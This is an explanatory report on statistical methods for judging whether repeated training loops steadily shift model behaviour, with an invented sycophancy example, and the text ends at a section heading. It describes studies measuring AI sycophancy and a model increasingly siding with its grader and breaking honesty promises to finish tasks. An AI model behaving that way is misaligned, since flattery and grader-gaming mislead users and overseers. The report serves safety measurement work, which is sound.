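# Statistical standards for claiming that a training loop steadily shifts model behaviour

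## What a training loop is and what can vary in it

A training loop trains an AI model repeatedly, with each pass using the model from the previous pass or text that model wrote. Developers use loops to improve a model without paying for new human data. Safety researchers use them to test whether repeated training pushes behaviour in an unwanted direction, such as towards sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Both groups measure the model after each pass and sometimes report that a score rises or falls steadily. These reports often rely on a few scores from a single run of the loop, and chance affects every score, so scores can rise across passes even when nothing in the loop pushes the behaviour upwards. Statistical standards are meant to distinguish these chance trends from changes the loop causes.

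A round is one pass of the loop, and round 0 is the starting model. A run is one execution of the loop from the starting model through all the rounds. The recipe is the data, method and settings that fully specify the loop. Two runs of the same recipe can produce different final models because the software makes many random choices. A seed is the number that fixes those choices.

The models in this report are large language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally draw each token at random from a probability distribution. Pretraining on a large body of text gives them general ability, and developers then adjust their behaviour in post-training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts post-training methods by whether the text comes from outside or has just been produced by the model itself. Many loops use the model's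 own text, so what the model writes in one round affects what it writes in the next.

### One round, step by step

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind, tried on small models from Google's Gemma 4 family. The model receives only topic names, such as "college_mathematics", and no human-written problems. For each topic it writes a question, a rationale and a candidate answer.

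The software then filters the items. It keeps an item only if the model reaches the same answer again when it sees the question without its own notes and when the question is reworded. It also discards questions that the model in training already gets right on every one of several attempts, judged against the candidate answer, since the model has little left to learn from them.

Training then uses two copies of the model. The student copy is given only the question and writes a solution. The teacher copy also gets the rationale and the answer, and training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are a running average of the student's. The next round uses new questions.

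The model is tested on separate material. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the smaller Gemma model scored 37.5% at round 0, 43.1% after three rounds, 47.7% after seven, and 46.2% after both twelve and twenty. "The model after seven rounds" needs a definition, because the training produces a teacher copy and a student copy. Sick and colleagues scored the teacher copy; the student copy reached 45.9%.

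Other loops have the same outline but different parts. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which the model supplies its own reward. The model after round t, πₜ, produces two replies to each prompt x. The reward for a reply y is log πₜ(y | x), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. Training raises the expected reward, with a penalty for moving far from πₜ, and produces πₜ₊₁. Because both the data and the reward come from the current model, a change in one round alters the text and the scoring of the next.

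A test like MMLU can be scored against right answers, but sycophancy needs a judge, meaning another model or a classifier, to decide whether a reply shows it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied sycophancy and six other traits this way. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rated replies to 12 questions per trait, scoring each reply from 1 to 100 for that trait.

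### Restarted and continual loops

Sick and colleagues use a continual loop, in which each round starts with the weights from the end of the previous one. A restarted loop trains the original model on new data every round, so only the data pass from round to round.

Roe and colleagues ran both restarted and continual loops. In the restarted loops, they gave a model a trait through a small set of examples, let it write replies or documents, trained the original model on that text, and repeated. Traits mostly held steady or faded. The continual loops used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one reply over another. The favoured replies came from the latest model and the disfavoured ones from the original. Traits grew under a wide range of settings. When they kept the preference method but restarted from the original model each round, the growth mostly disappeared,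 and in the one configuration where it still occurred, it stopped after the second round. This suggests that carrying the weights from one round to the next was the main cause of the growth, at least with the small data sets and single-turn prompts of this study.

Some designs fall between continual and restarted loops. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) trains a new adapter, a small set of extra weights, in each round and attaches it to the original model rather than on top of the last adapter, but the training data include those of earlier rounds. A paper that mentions only "iterative training" doesn't specify whether weights or data carry over. This matters for any argument about chance, because an accident in round 1 can reach round 4 through both the weights and the data in a continual loop, but only through the data in a restarted one.

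### Where chance enters

Because a model draws its tokens at random, the same model can give a sycophantic reply to a prompt today and a frank one tomorrow. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise. He separates it from data noise, which arises because the researcher happened to pick these prompts and not others that would have served equally well. The two add up exactly when one expresses them as variances (average squared distances from the mean):

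total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Here the data variance is how much the model's expected score differs from prompt to prompt, and the prediction variance is how much its score on one prompt differs from reply to reply. Together they make up the evaluation noise of a fixed model. Sampling several replies per prompt reduces the noise from prediction variance, but only adding more prompts reduces the noise from data variance.

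Repeating an evaluation on the same prompts measures prediction noise but not data noise. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. Rerunning the test will always produce the same gap, but the gap is weak evidence that the second model is better, because the number correct would typically vary by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to another. A researcher can assess data noise by testing new prompts or by estimating it from the spread of scores across the existing ones. Whether data noise matters depends on the claim, so *New Report*, released by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions.

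The judge also adds random error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) and *Rating Roulette* (2025) both examine whether a judge repeats its verdict on an identical reply, and often it does not. On one benchmark in *Rating Roulette*, the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Scoring the saved replies again reveals this inconsistency but not a constant error, such as consistently mistaking politeness for sycophancy. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions as separate sources of error that adding prompts does not reduce. Detecting these errors requires testing other judges and other wordings.

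Evaluating the same model twice cannot reveal the effect of the training seed, because the weights have not changed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration three times with different seeds. The seed set the adapter's initial values and the order of the training data. The test questions stayed the same and the models always took the most probable token, so any difference in score had to come from training. That difference was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been trying to explain. They compare the exercise to measuring one object twice to learn the ruler's precision before claiming that two objects differ in length.

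Ordinary evaluations add their own noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five models that differed only in training seed, and found that randomness in training and randomness in the replies compound. Using more prompts does not remove the training noise. Wang explains that sampling noise affects each prompt separately and tends to average out, whereas a training seed can shift the answers to many prompts together.

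In a loop, this kind of chance recurs every round and its effects can accumulate. A chance effect of training at round 2 carries into the model that enters round 3, whereas an unlucky evaluation score normally does not. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) models repeated training on a model's own output as a random walk, in which each round takes a random step from the last round's estimate, and the step is smaller when the round uses more data. Such a walk can move in the same direction for several rounds by chance alone. Evaluation noise can also carry over when the loop uses scores to decide what to keep. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines loops of this type that revise AI agents round by round, and reports that runs with an identical start drifted further apart as the rounds went on.

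Early differences between models can fade over a loop's rounds instead of accumulating. Fu and colleagues prove that, in their idealised self-rewarding loop, the influence of a poor starting model on their error bound fades exponentially with the number of rounds. Only further runs can show which happens under a given recipe, and those runs need to include retraining the first model. Roe and colleagues repeated several restarted loops in which a trait had grown. Some repeats showed the growth again when they kept the same trait-carrying first model and used new seeds afterwards, but none did when they retrained that first model too.

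The seed also has to change between rounds within a run. *Break Step* (2026) studies restarted loops in which the sampler replays the same random draws every round. The same chance effects then recur each round and act on the model like a steady push.

### The statistical terms

Most statistical tests start from a null hypothesis, usually the assumption that some effect is zero. Suppose a researcher suspects that a judge favours the first of two replies. The researcher shows it eight pairs of identical replies, and it picks the first reply in seven of the eight pairs. Under the null hypothesis, the judge is equally likely to pick either reply, and each verdict is independent of the others.

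The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the calculation hold. The probability of seven or eight first places out of eight is 9/256, or about 0.035. This p-value is one-sided because it counts only results in the suspected direction. A two-sided p-value also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction (no first places or one), which makes it 0.070. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, only the one-sided result is "statistically significant", so the researcher has to choose between the two tests before seeing the data.

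*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings of such numbers. The calculation of a p-value assumes that chance alone was at work, so a p-value of 0.035 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3.5% chance of being true, or that chance produced the result with that probability. A small p-value also does not show which assumption is false. The judge may be fair, for example, but its verdicts may not be independent. This matters for training loops because "chance alone" may mean either noisy scores around a constant behaviour or behaviour that itself changes at random.

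Power is the probability that a test will reject the null hypothesis when a specified effect exists. If the judge picks the first reply 80% of the time, it has only about a 50% chance of picking it at least seven times in eight. The one-sided test therefore has about 50% power against that bias, so failing to find the bias would be poor evidence that the judge is fair.

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from its average over many repetitions of the study. For a share p of N independent prompts, with one reply each, it is √(p(1 − p)/N). A share of 20% on 400 prompts has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

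A 95% confidence interval is the range of values that a two-sided test at the 0.05 cut-off would not reject. It runs roughly 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about 16% to 24%. The 95% means that, over many studies, 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true value, provided that every assumption held. This interval accounts for sampled answers and the choice of prompts but not for the training seed, which can change the conclusion. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), models trained with one seed seemed to improve steadily with more training data, and the interval for one of the steps excluded zero, but the pattern disappeared with new seeds.

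### An invented example

In an invented example, a laboratory runs a four-round training loop once on a chat model. At round 0 and after each later round, the model gives one reply to each of the same 400 prompts, and a judge marks each reply as sycophantic or not.

| Round | Sycophantic replies out of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 82 | 20.5% |
| 2 | 96 | 24.0% |
| 3 | 98 | 24.5% |
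| 4 | 108 | 27.0% |

The count never falls, and it ends 28 replies, or 7 percentage points, higher than it began. Two of the four increases are only two replies each. Has the loop steadily shifted the model towards sycophancy?

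## What "steadily shifts" can mean

Whether the loop steadily shifts a model's behaviour depends on what "steadily" and "the loop" mean. "Steadily" may mean that the model's score ended higher than it began, that it never fell, or that it rose in every round. "The loop" may mean this one run or the training recipe in general.

Published claims can be just as ambiguous. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one run of reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding it. They gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about what the grader (the program that scores answers) rewards, and measured how far behaviour followed those beliefs. They report that siding with the grader "trends upward throughout RL training". The main evidence is an average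 over 14 coding evaluations, and the trend is stronger in some than in others. This claim could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the last version sides with the grader more than the first, that the tendency never weakened during training, or that it would grow again if OpenAI repeated the training.

### Three shapes

Let μ₀, μ₁, …, μ_R be the true levels of the behaviour at rounds 0 to R. The true level of a round is the score its model would get from the same judge on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. The observed score is that level plus evaluation noise. For a behaviour that rises, a claim can have one of three shapes:

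| Shape | Definition | Example of true levels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Net shift | μ_R > μ₀ | 20, 26, 22, 25, 27 |
| Ordered trend | μ₀ ≤ μ₁ ≤ … ≤ μ_R, with at least one rise | 20, 20, 27, 27, 27 |
| Increase at every round | μ₀ < μ₁ < … < μ_R | 20, 21, 23, 26, 27 |

An increase at every round implies an ordered trend, and an ordered trend implies a net shift, but neither implication holds in reverse. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Monotonicity in asset returns*, show how easily a researcher can confuse them. They simulated ten investment portfolios whose true returns rose overall but dipped at every second portfolio. When the steps were large, a test comparing the last portfolio with the first was significant in 77% of the simulations. The last portfolio's true return was higher, so those results were correct, but the test did not check the order of the returns in between.

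An ordered trend is hard to establish. Romano and Wolf (2013), in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, remark that it is not clear how to set up a test for one. Flat stretches make this difficult because a flat step and a fall of a hundredth of a point produce practically the same data, yet only the fall breaks the ordering. Some tests therefore take the ordering as the null hypothesis and look for evidence against it. Patton and Timmermann object that noisy data will seldom contradict the ordering, and that a completely flat sequence also passes.

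A researcher can still establish the looser claim that no round brought a fall larger than some stated tolerance. In the invented example, the data rule out falls of more than about 4.5 points in any round, if one treats the rounds as independent samples. That limit is large compared with the total rise of 7 points.

### Two scopes

A claim about this run concerns the five models that the laboratory has saved. Their true levels are fixed, and with enough prompts the laboratory could measure them as precisely as it liked. A claim about the recipe concerns the levels that the same loop would produce with other seeds, and only further runs can reveal how much those vary. Crossing the shapes with the scopes gives six claims:

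| Shape | This run | The recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Net shift | The round-4 model is more sycophantic than the starting model | Averaged over runs, round 4 is above round 0 |
| Ordered trend | No model is less sycophantic than the one before, and at least one is more so | The average over runs never falls and rises at least once |
| Increase at every round | Every model is more sycophantic than the one before | The average over runs rises at every round |

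The average across runs can rise at every round even if no single run does. Suppose one run has true levels of 20, 24, 22 and 26, and another has 20, 20, 26 and 24. Each falls once, but their average goes 20, 22, 24, 25. Someone who wants to know whether to expect the next run to rise at every round therefore needs a claim about the share of runs that do so, not just about the average.

One of Højmark and colleagues' tests compared an early and a late version of a model from a single training run. The model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when trained to believe that it rewarded honesty. The late version did so 87% and 9% of the time. The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which evaluation noise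 cannot explain with about 300 samples per condition. This is strong evidence of a net shift between the two versions, but it does not show what happened between them or, because there was only one run, how far the growth depended on the seed.

### Claiming that nothing changed

Sometimes the claim is that a loop does not shift behaviour. For example, Roe and colleagues call a trait "maintained" when it stays roughly constant. A non-significant test does not establish that behaviour stayed roughly constant. Wellek and Blettner state in *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials* that a negative result in an ordinary two-sided test does not prove that two treatments are equivalent.

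In the first round of the invented example, sycophantic replies went from 80 to 82 out of 400. This change is far from statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +6 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no change or with a rise nearly as large as that of the whole run. To claim "no shift", the laboratory would have to name a margin and show with an equivalence test that the change lies inside it.

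### Testing for an increase at every round

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, worked out how to test such claims in product inspection. An upholstery fabric, for example, is acceptable only if it meets separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. Berger's rule is to test each property at the ordinary 5% level and accept the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

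Applied to a loop, the rule requires a significant one-sided increase from each round to the next. Each test can use the ordinary 5% level. Running several tests usually calls for a stricter level, because every test adds another chance of a false positive, but here the researcher accepts the claim only if every test is significant. Suppose the claim is false because round 3 brought no increase. The researcher can wrongly accept it only if the test for round 3 is significant, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other rounds to pass as well cannot raise that rate, whether or not the tests are independent. Berger also proves that the error rate can come arbitrarily close to 5% when one step is exactly zero and all the others are so large that they always pass.

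For each step in the invented example, one can compute z, the change divided by its standard error. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a z above 1.645. Treating the rounds as independent samples gives:

| Step | Change (points) | z | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Round 1 to 2 | 3.5 | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| Round 2 to 3 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Round 3 to 4 | 2.5 | 0.81 | 0.21 |

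None of the four steps passes on its own. The p-value for the whole claim is the largest of the four steps' p-values, about 0.43. The change from round 0 to round 4 has a z of about 2.3, so the data support a net shift in this run but give almost no support to an increase at every round.

The rule has low power. If each of four independent tests has 80% power, all four pass only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. To reach 80% for the whole claim, each test would need about 95% power. Neighbouring steps also share a score, which lowers power further, because a score that is high by chance at round 2 makes the step into round 2 look larger and the step out of it look smaller.

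Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, constructed a test for claims of this kind that has the same maximum error rate as Berger's simple rule and more power. Romano and Wolf show, however, that with large samples Berger's rule is the most powerful test in which stronger evidence at every step can never turn a pass into a failure, so a more powerful test has to give up that property.

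A more tempting way to gain power is to choose too narrow a null hypothesis. In Patton and Timmermann's own test for a steady increase, the null is that every step is zero or negative. A sequence that rises in three rounds and stays flat in one fits neither this null nor the claim, and Romano and Wolf show that the test can wrongly find a steady increase in such cases. The test compares the smallest step with a threshold, set so that when all the steps are truly flat, they all exceed it only 5% of the time. With four independent steps, a single flat step therefore exceeds the threshold with probability 0.05^(1/4), or 47%. If the other three steps are large enough to exceed it reliably, the test is wrong 47% of the time. In Romano and Wolf's simulations with ten steps, the error rate reached about 70%.

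People make the same mistake informally when they argue that five ascending scores could hardly come from a model that never changed. That is a reason to think the model changed at some point, but it doesn't show that the true level rose in every round, because a model that changed in only one or two rounds could also produce such scores.

### The shape that theory predicts

In some theories of training loops, most of the change comes early. Fu and colleagues, whose analysis of self-rewarding loops has the influence of a poor starting model fading exponentially, give a bound on the final model's error that contains the term

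√κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)

κ₀ is large when the starting model spreads its probability over many replies, n is the number of training examples per round, and T is the number of rounds. c is the lowest probability, across all prompts and rounds, of the model's most likely reply. Each further round divides the term by √(1 + √(nc)), which is about 3.3 if n is 10,000 and c is 0.01. Fu and colleagues point out that published self-rewarding experiments also show large early gains followed by a plateau.

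The result is only an upper bound, so the error must stay below the curve but need not follow it. "Error" here also means that the model puts too little probability on its top-ranked reply, which is very different from sycophancy.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, reach a similar curve from a different starting point. They assume that a model improves because it is better at picking a good reply from several than at writing one, and that the speed of improvement depends on the gap between the two abilities. As training closes the gap, improvement slows, and the model's average uncertainty about its replies approaches a limit:

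U(t) ≈ U_∞ + A·e^(−λt)

The curve fitted their experimental results on several models, but they chose the equations to describe such data rather than deriving them from how training changes the weights.

If sycophancy followed a curve like this, each step would be a fixed fraction of the one before. A rise of 7 points over four rounds, with each step half the size of the one before, would consist of steps of 3.7, 1.9, 0.9 and 0.5 points. The true level would rise at every round, but with 400 prompts the standard error of each step is about 3 points, so the final rise would be practically undetectable. In Patton and Timmermann's simulations, their test detected a true steady increase 47% of the time when the steps were equal, but only 30% of the time when 80% of the same total rise came in the first half. Comparing the last level with the first detected the increase 59% of the time in both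 cases, because that comparison does not depend on how the rise is spread.

Some loops level off later. Sick and colleagues' Gemma loop made all its MMLU gains by round seven of twenty, but in Roe and colleagues' continual loops, the scores that rose kept rising until they saturated. Researchers cannot assume either pattern for a recipe they have not studied before.

This matters for tests that fit a straight line. If the true levels lie on a line, a positive slope means an increase at every round, and Romano and Wolf note that one test of the slope is then enough. On a curve that levels off, a positive slope can still show that the behaviour rose, but not that the late rounds contributed. The slope also depends on how many rounds the researcher ran. For the halving steps above, it is 1.7 points per round over four rounds and 0.75 over eight. Extending the four-round line to round 8 would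 predict 34.7% sycophantic replies, whereas the curve reaches only 27.4%. Ordinary regression also treats the bend as noise, so even if the laboratory could measure the five levels behind the four-round line perfectly, the standard test of the slope would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.02.

### Fixing the claim in advance

Researchers should specify the claim's shape, scope and expected direction before seeing any scores. A one-sided test requires the direction. A dip at round 3 is evidence against an increase at every round but is compatible with a net shift, so researchers who have not committed to a shape can switch to one that the data still allow.

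The claim also needs to specify the smallest change that would affect a decision, such as whether to release the model, because a large enough evaluation makes almost any difference statistically significant. With 100,000 prompts per round, a rise from 20% to 20.5% would have a z of about 2.8.

Roe and colleagues set such a threshold, counting a trait as amplified if, in any round from the fourth onwards, it scores at least 15 points out of 100 above the first trait-carrying model. Only 12 of their 270 trials with document training met this standard. This is a loose definition of a net shift, since a trait that rose and then fell back would still qualify. They chose 15 points mainly to stay above the noise of their judging method. That is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but the threshold reflects what the study could detect, and a smaller rise in sycophancy might still matter to users.

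Finally, the author should state which result would count against the claim. Otherwise it is easy to treat every rise as a finding and every dip as noise. Suppose the laboratory had predicted before round 1 that the share of sycophantic replies in this run would be at least 5 points higher at round 4 than at round 0, and had agreed to compute lower and upper one-sided 95% bounds for the change. A lower bound above 5 points would support the claim, and an upper bound below 5 points would count against it. The observed rise of 7 points has bounds of about 2 and 12, so the claim remains undecided, although the data support a net shift of some size.

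## How much one evaluation score can move by chance

The last section calculated the z-values as if the five rounds were separate samples of 400 replies each. But the laboratory gave every model the same 400 prompts, which allows a more precise comparison. Other features of the data could make the comparison less precise, for example if some prompts are rewordings of others. The laboratory has to go back to the individual replies to find out how precise the comparison is.

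### From scored replies to an error bar

An evaluation produces one score per prompt and reports the average as an estimate of the true level. For n independent prompts with scores s₁ to sₙ and average s̄, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the average as

SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

When every score is 0 or 1, this is practically the same as the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) for a share. For graded scores, such as a judge's ratings from 1 to 100, researchers need the general version. Miller points out that Meta's Llama 3 report used the 0-or-1 formula even for fractional scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

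In the invented example, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points at round 0 and 2.2 at round 4. The 95% intervals run from 16.1% to 23.9% and from 22.6% to 31.4%. They overlap slightly, but the change can still be statistically significant because the standard error of the difference between two independent samples is less than the sum of their separate errors. Here it is √(2.0² + 2.2²) = 3.0 points, so the change of 7.0 points has a 95% interval of 1.1 to 12.9 points, which excludes zero.

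### Small test sets

The factor 1.96 in these intervals comes from the normal distribution. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies using it because the average of many independent scores is approximately normal. With few prompts, the approximation can fail badly. If a model gives no sycophantic replies to 30 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though the model might still be sycophantic on other prompts.

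Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true success rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate simulated 200 test sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with smaller test sets. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed scores, failed in the same way. It cannot help with 30 zeros, because every new sample also consists of zeros.

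For a single share, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. One is the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate that would make the observed share p̂ unsurprising, and it uses the standard error that each of those rates would imply:

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) ) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 0 out of 30, this gives 0% to 11.4%. The other is a Bayesian interval, which assumes at first that all rates are equally likely and then updates that assumption with the data. After S sycophantic replies to N prompts, the updated distribution for the rate is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and the interval covers its middle 95%. For 0 out of 30, it runs from 0.1% to 11.2%.

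The Bayesian method had an advantage in the main simulations because it assumed the same even spread of rates that generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also simulated models that mostly do well or mostly do badly, and the Bayesian intervals were generally still at least as accurate as the CLT intervals.

Researchers disagree about how many prompts the normal approximation needs. Wang uses it above about 100, whereas Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a cut-off and argue that the better methods take no extra effort. The choice of method hardly matters in the invented example, where the Wilson interval at round 0 is 16.4% to 24.2%, almost the same as before. It would matter if the laboratory split its 400 prompts into a dozen topics and reported each one, or if the behaviour were rare.

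### Related prompts

All the formulas so far assume the prompts are independent. Suppose instead that the 400 prompts are 100 scenarios in four wordings each. A model that flatters the user in one wording will often do so in the other three, so these four replies contain less information than replies to four unrelated prompts.

If every group has m prompts and the correlation between scores in a group is ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a test of models' cultural values, gives it as

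design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

With m = 4 and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. The standard error at round 0 rises from 2.0 to 2.8 points, and the 400 prompts give about as much precision as 210 unrelated ones.

Miller recommends a more general correction, the clustered standard error, which works directly from the scores and allows groups of different sizes:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

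The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts within the same group. If prompts in a group tend to score above or below the average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the scores in a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. The size of the correction is hard to guess, so researchers have to calculate it.

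The correction needs many groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, and puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% when there are only 11 to 20 groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with small grouped test sets, clustered CLT intervals were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the groups gave the right coverage at every size. Researchers who use the bootstrap must resample whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does by treating the paraphrases of each question as one group.

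### Several replies to each prompt

If the laboratory averages the scores of K replies per prompt, the variance of the overall score is

(data variance + prediction variance / K) / n

Miller considers a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. Averaging two answers per question cuts the total variance by a third, averaging four cuts it by half, and averaging six cuts it by five ninths. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because they don't reduce the data variance.

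The laboratory can estimate the prediction variance and data variance for its own model by sampling a second set of replies from the round-0 model. Suppose the verdict differs between the two sets on 52 of the 400 prompts. The average probability that two independent replies to the same prompt get different verdicts is twice the prediction variance, so the prediction variance is 52/400/2 = 0.065. The total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the data variance is 0.16 − 0.065 = 0.095. With five replies per prompt, the standard error would fall from 2.0 points to √((0.095 + 0.065/5)/400) = 0.016, or 1.6 points.

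A researcher who treated the 2,000 replies as independent would instead report a standard error of √(0.16/2,000), or 0.9 points. This is the same mistake as ignoring related prompts, because the five replies to each prompt form a group. Miller recommends averaging the replies to each prompt, then calculating the standard error from the 400 averages.

The second set of replies can also be used to check the whole analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model. If the analysis often finds a "change" between two such samples, its error bars are too narrow.

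Comparing replies prompt by prompt estimates prediction noise much better than rerunning the evaluation a few times and measuring the spread of the overall scores. Wang simulated 100 questions with five random answers each and estimated the noise both ways. The estimate from the five overall scores had a variance about 500 times as large. When K is small, estimating the data variance also requires subtracting the remaining prediction variance, because an average of five replies still contains a fifth of it. In one of Wang's tests with five answers per question, skipping this subtraction left an error of about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

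Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. In an evaluation with one-token answers, a model at temperature zero always gives the more likely answer, so each prompt's rate becomes 0% or 100%. In the evenly spread case above, that triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4, which is as large as the original total. Wang found something similar on CRUXEval, a coding test: most of the noise was data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, but the total was about the same.

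A low temperature can also distort a trend. If training raised the chance of a sycophantic one-token answer from 20% to 40% on every prompt, an evaluation at temperature zero would show no change. If it raised the chance from 45% to 55%, the score would jump from 0% to 100%. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that the output of larger models can vary even at temperature zero.

### How far repeated evaluations spread

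Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, evaluated the same models 64 times each with different random draws. The models were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering. The tests included AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. Some of the results were:

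| Model size (parameters) | Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 43.3 | 31.2 |
| 7 billion | AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 70.0 | 54.4 |
| 32 billion | AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 83.3 | 71.8 |
| 1.5 billion | GPQA Diamond | 34.3 | 48.0 | 40.3 |
| 32 billion | GPQA Diamond | 61.1 | 75.8 | 67.4 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.7, 53.3, 53.3, 56.7 and 63.3 on its tenth to fourteenth evaluations on AIME 2024, although the model did not change between them. Prediction noise alone can therefore produce a sequence that, over rounds 0 to 4 of a training loop, would look like a gain of about 17 points with no declines. This stretch was hand-picked from 60 possible ones, so it does not show how often chance produces such a sequence.

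Fixing the seed hides this variation without removing it. Zhu and colleagues also evaluated the models with 16 fixed seeds, and the smallest model's AIME 2024 score ranged from 18.3 to 36.7 depending on the seed. Using one seed for every round does not solve the problem either, because, as Wang notes, fixing the seed only works for exactly the same model. A model with different weights produces different text from the same random draws.

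*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 seeds each and also found that scores varied by up to 15% on AIME 2024, where a single problem is worth more than 3 points. Averaging a few answers per problem helps but may not be enough. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba answered each problem on the same test eight times, yet three seeds gave averages of 42.9, 43.8 and 47.5.

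Zhu and colleagues propose choosing the number of repeats N from the spread s of the scores and the acceptable error ε:

N ≥ (z × s / ε)²

The smallest model needed 93 repeats on AIME 2024 and 26 on GPQA Diamond for its average score to have a 90% chance (z = 1.645) of being within 1 point of its expected score on those particular questions. Its 64 scores on AIME 2024 have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, which is the prediction noise. The formula for a share gives a total standard error of √(0.312 × 0.688/30), or 8.5 points. Subtracting the prediction noise variance from the total variance leaves about 6 points of data noise, which comes from the choice of questions and can't be reduced by more repeats.

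Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) report results with the same gap in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*. They trained models on their own majority answers and sampled 32 replies per prompt in every evaluation. When they re-evaluated fixed models with three seeds, the scores on AIME 2024 had standard deviations of only 0.7 to 1.2 points. To measure the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, they resampled the prompts 10,000 times, keeping each prompt's scores for both models together. One model's improvement of 12.1 points on AIME 2024 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 19.8. Another improvement, of 2.5 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, had an interval of −1.9 to 6.8. That interval includes zero, but the improvement might have looked like a clear gain if judged only by the seed-to-seed spread.

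The formulas can also understate prediction noise. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent sampling would predict, especially for AI agents. Repeating the full evaluation a few times is therefore a useful check on the calculated error, though so few runs give only an imprecise estimate.

### Comparing two rounds on the same prompts

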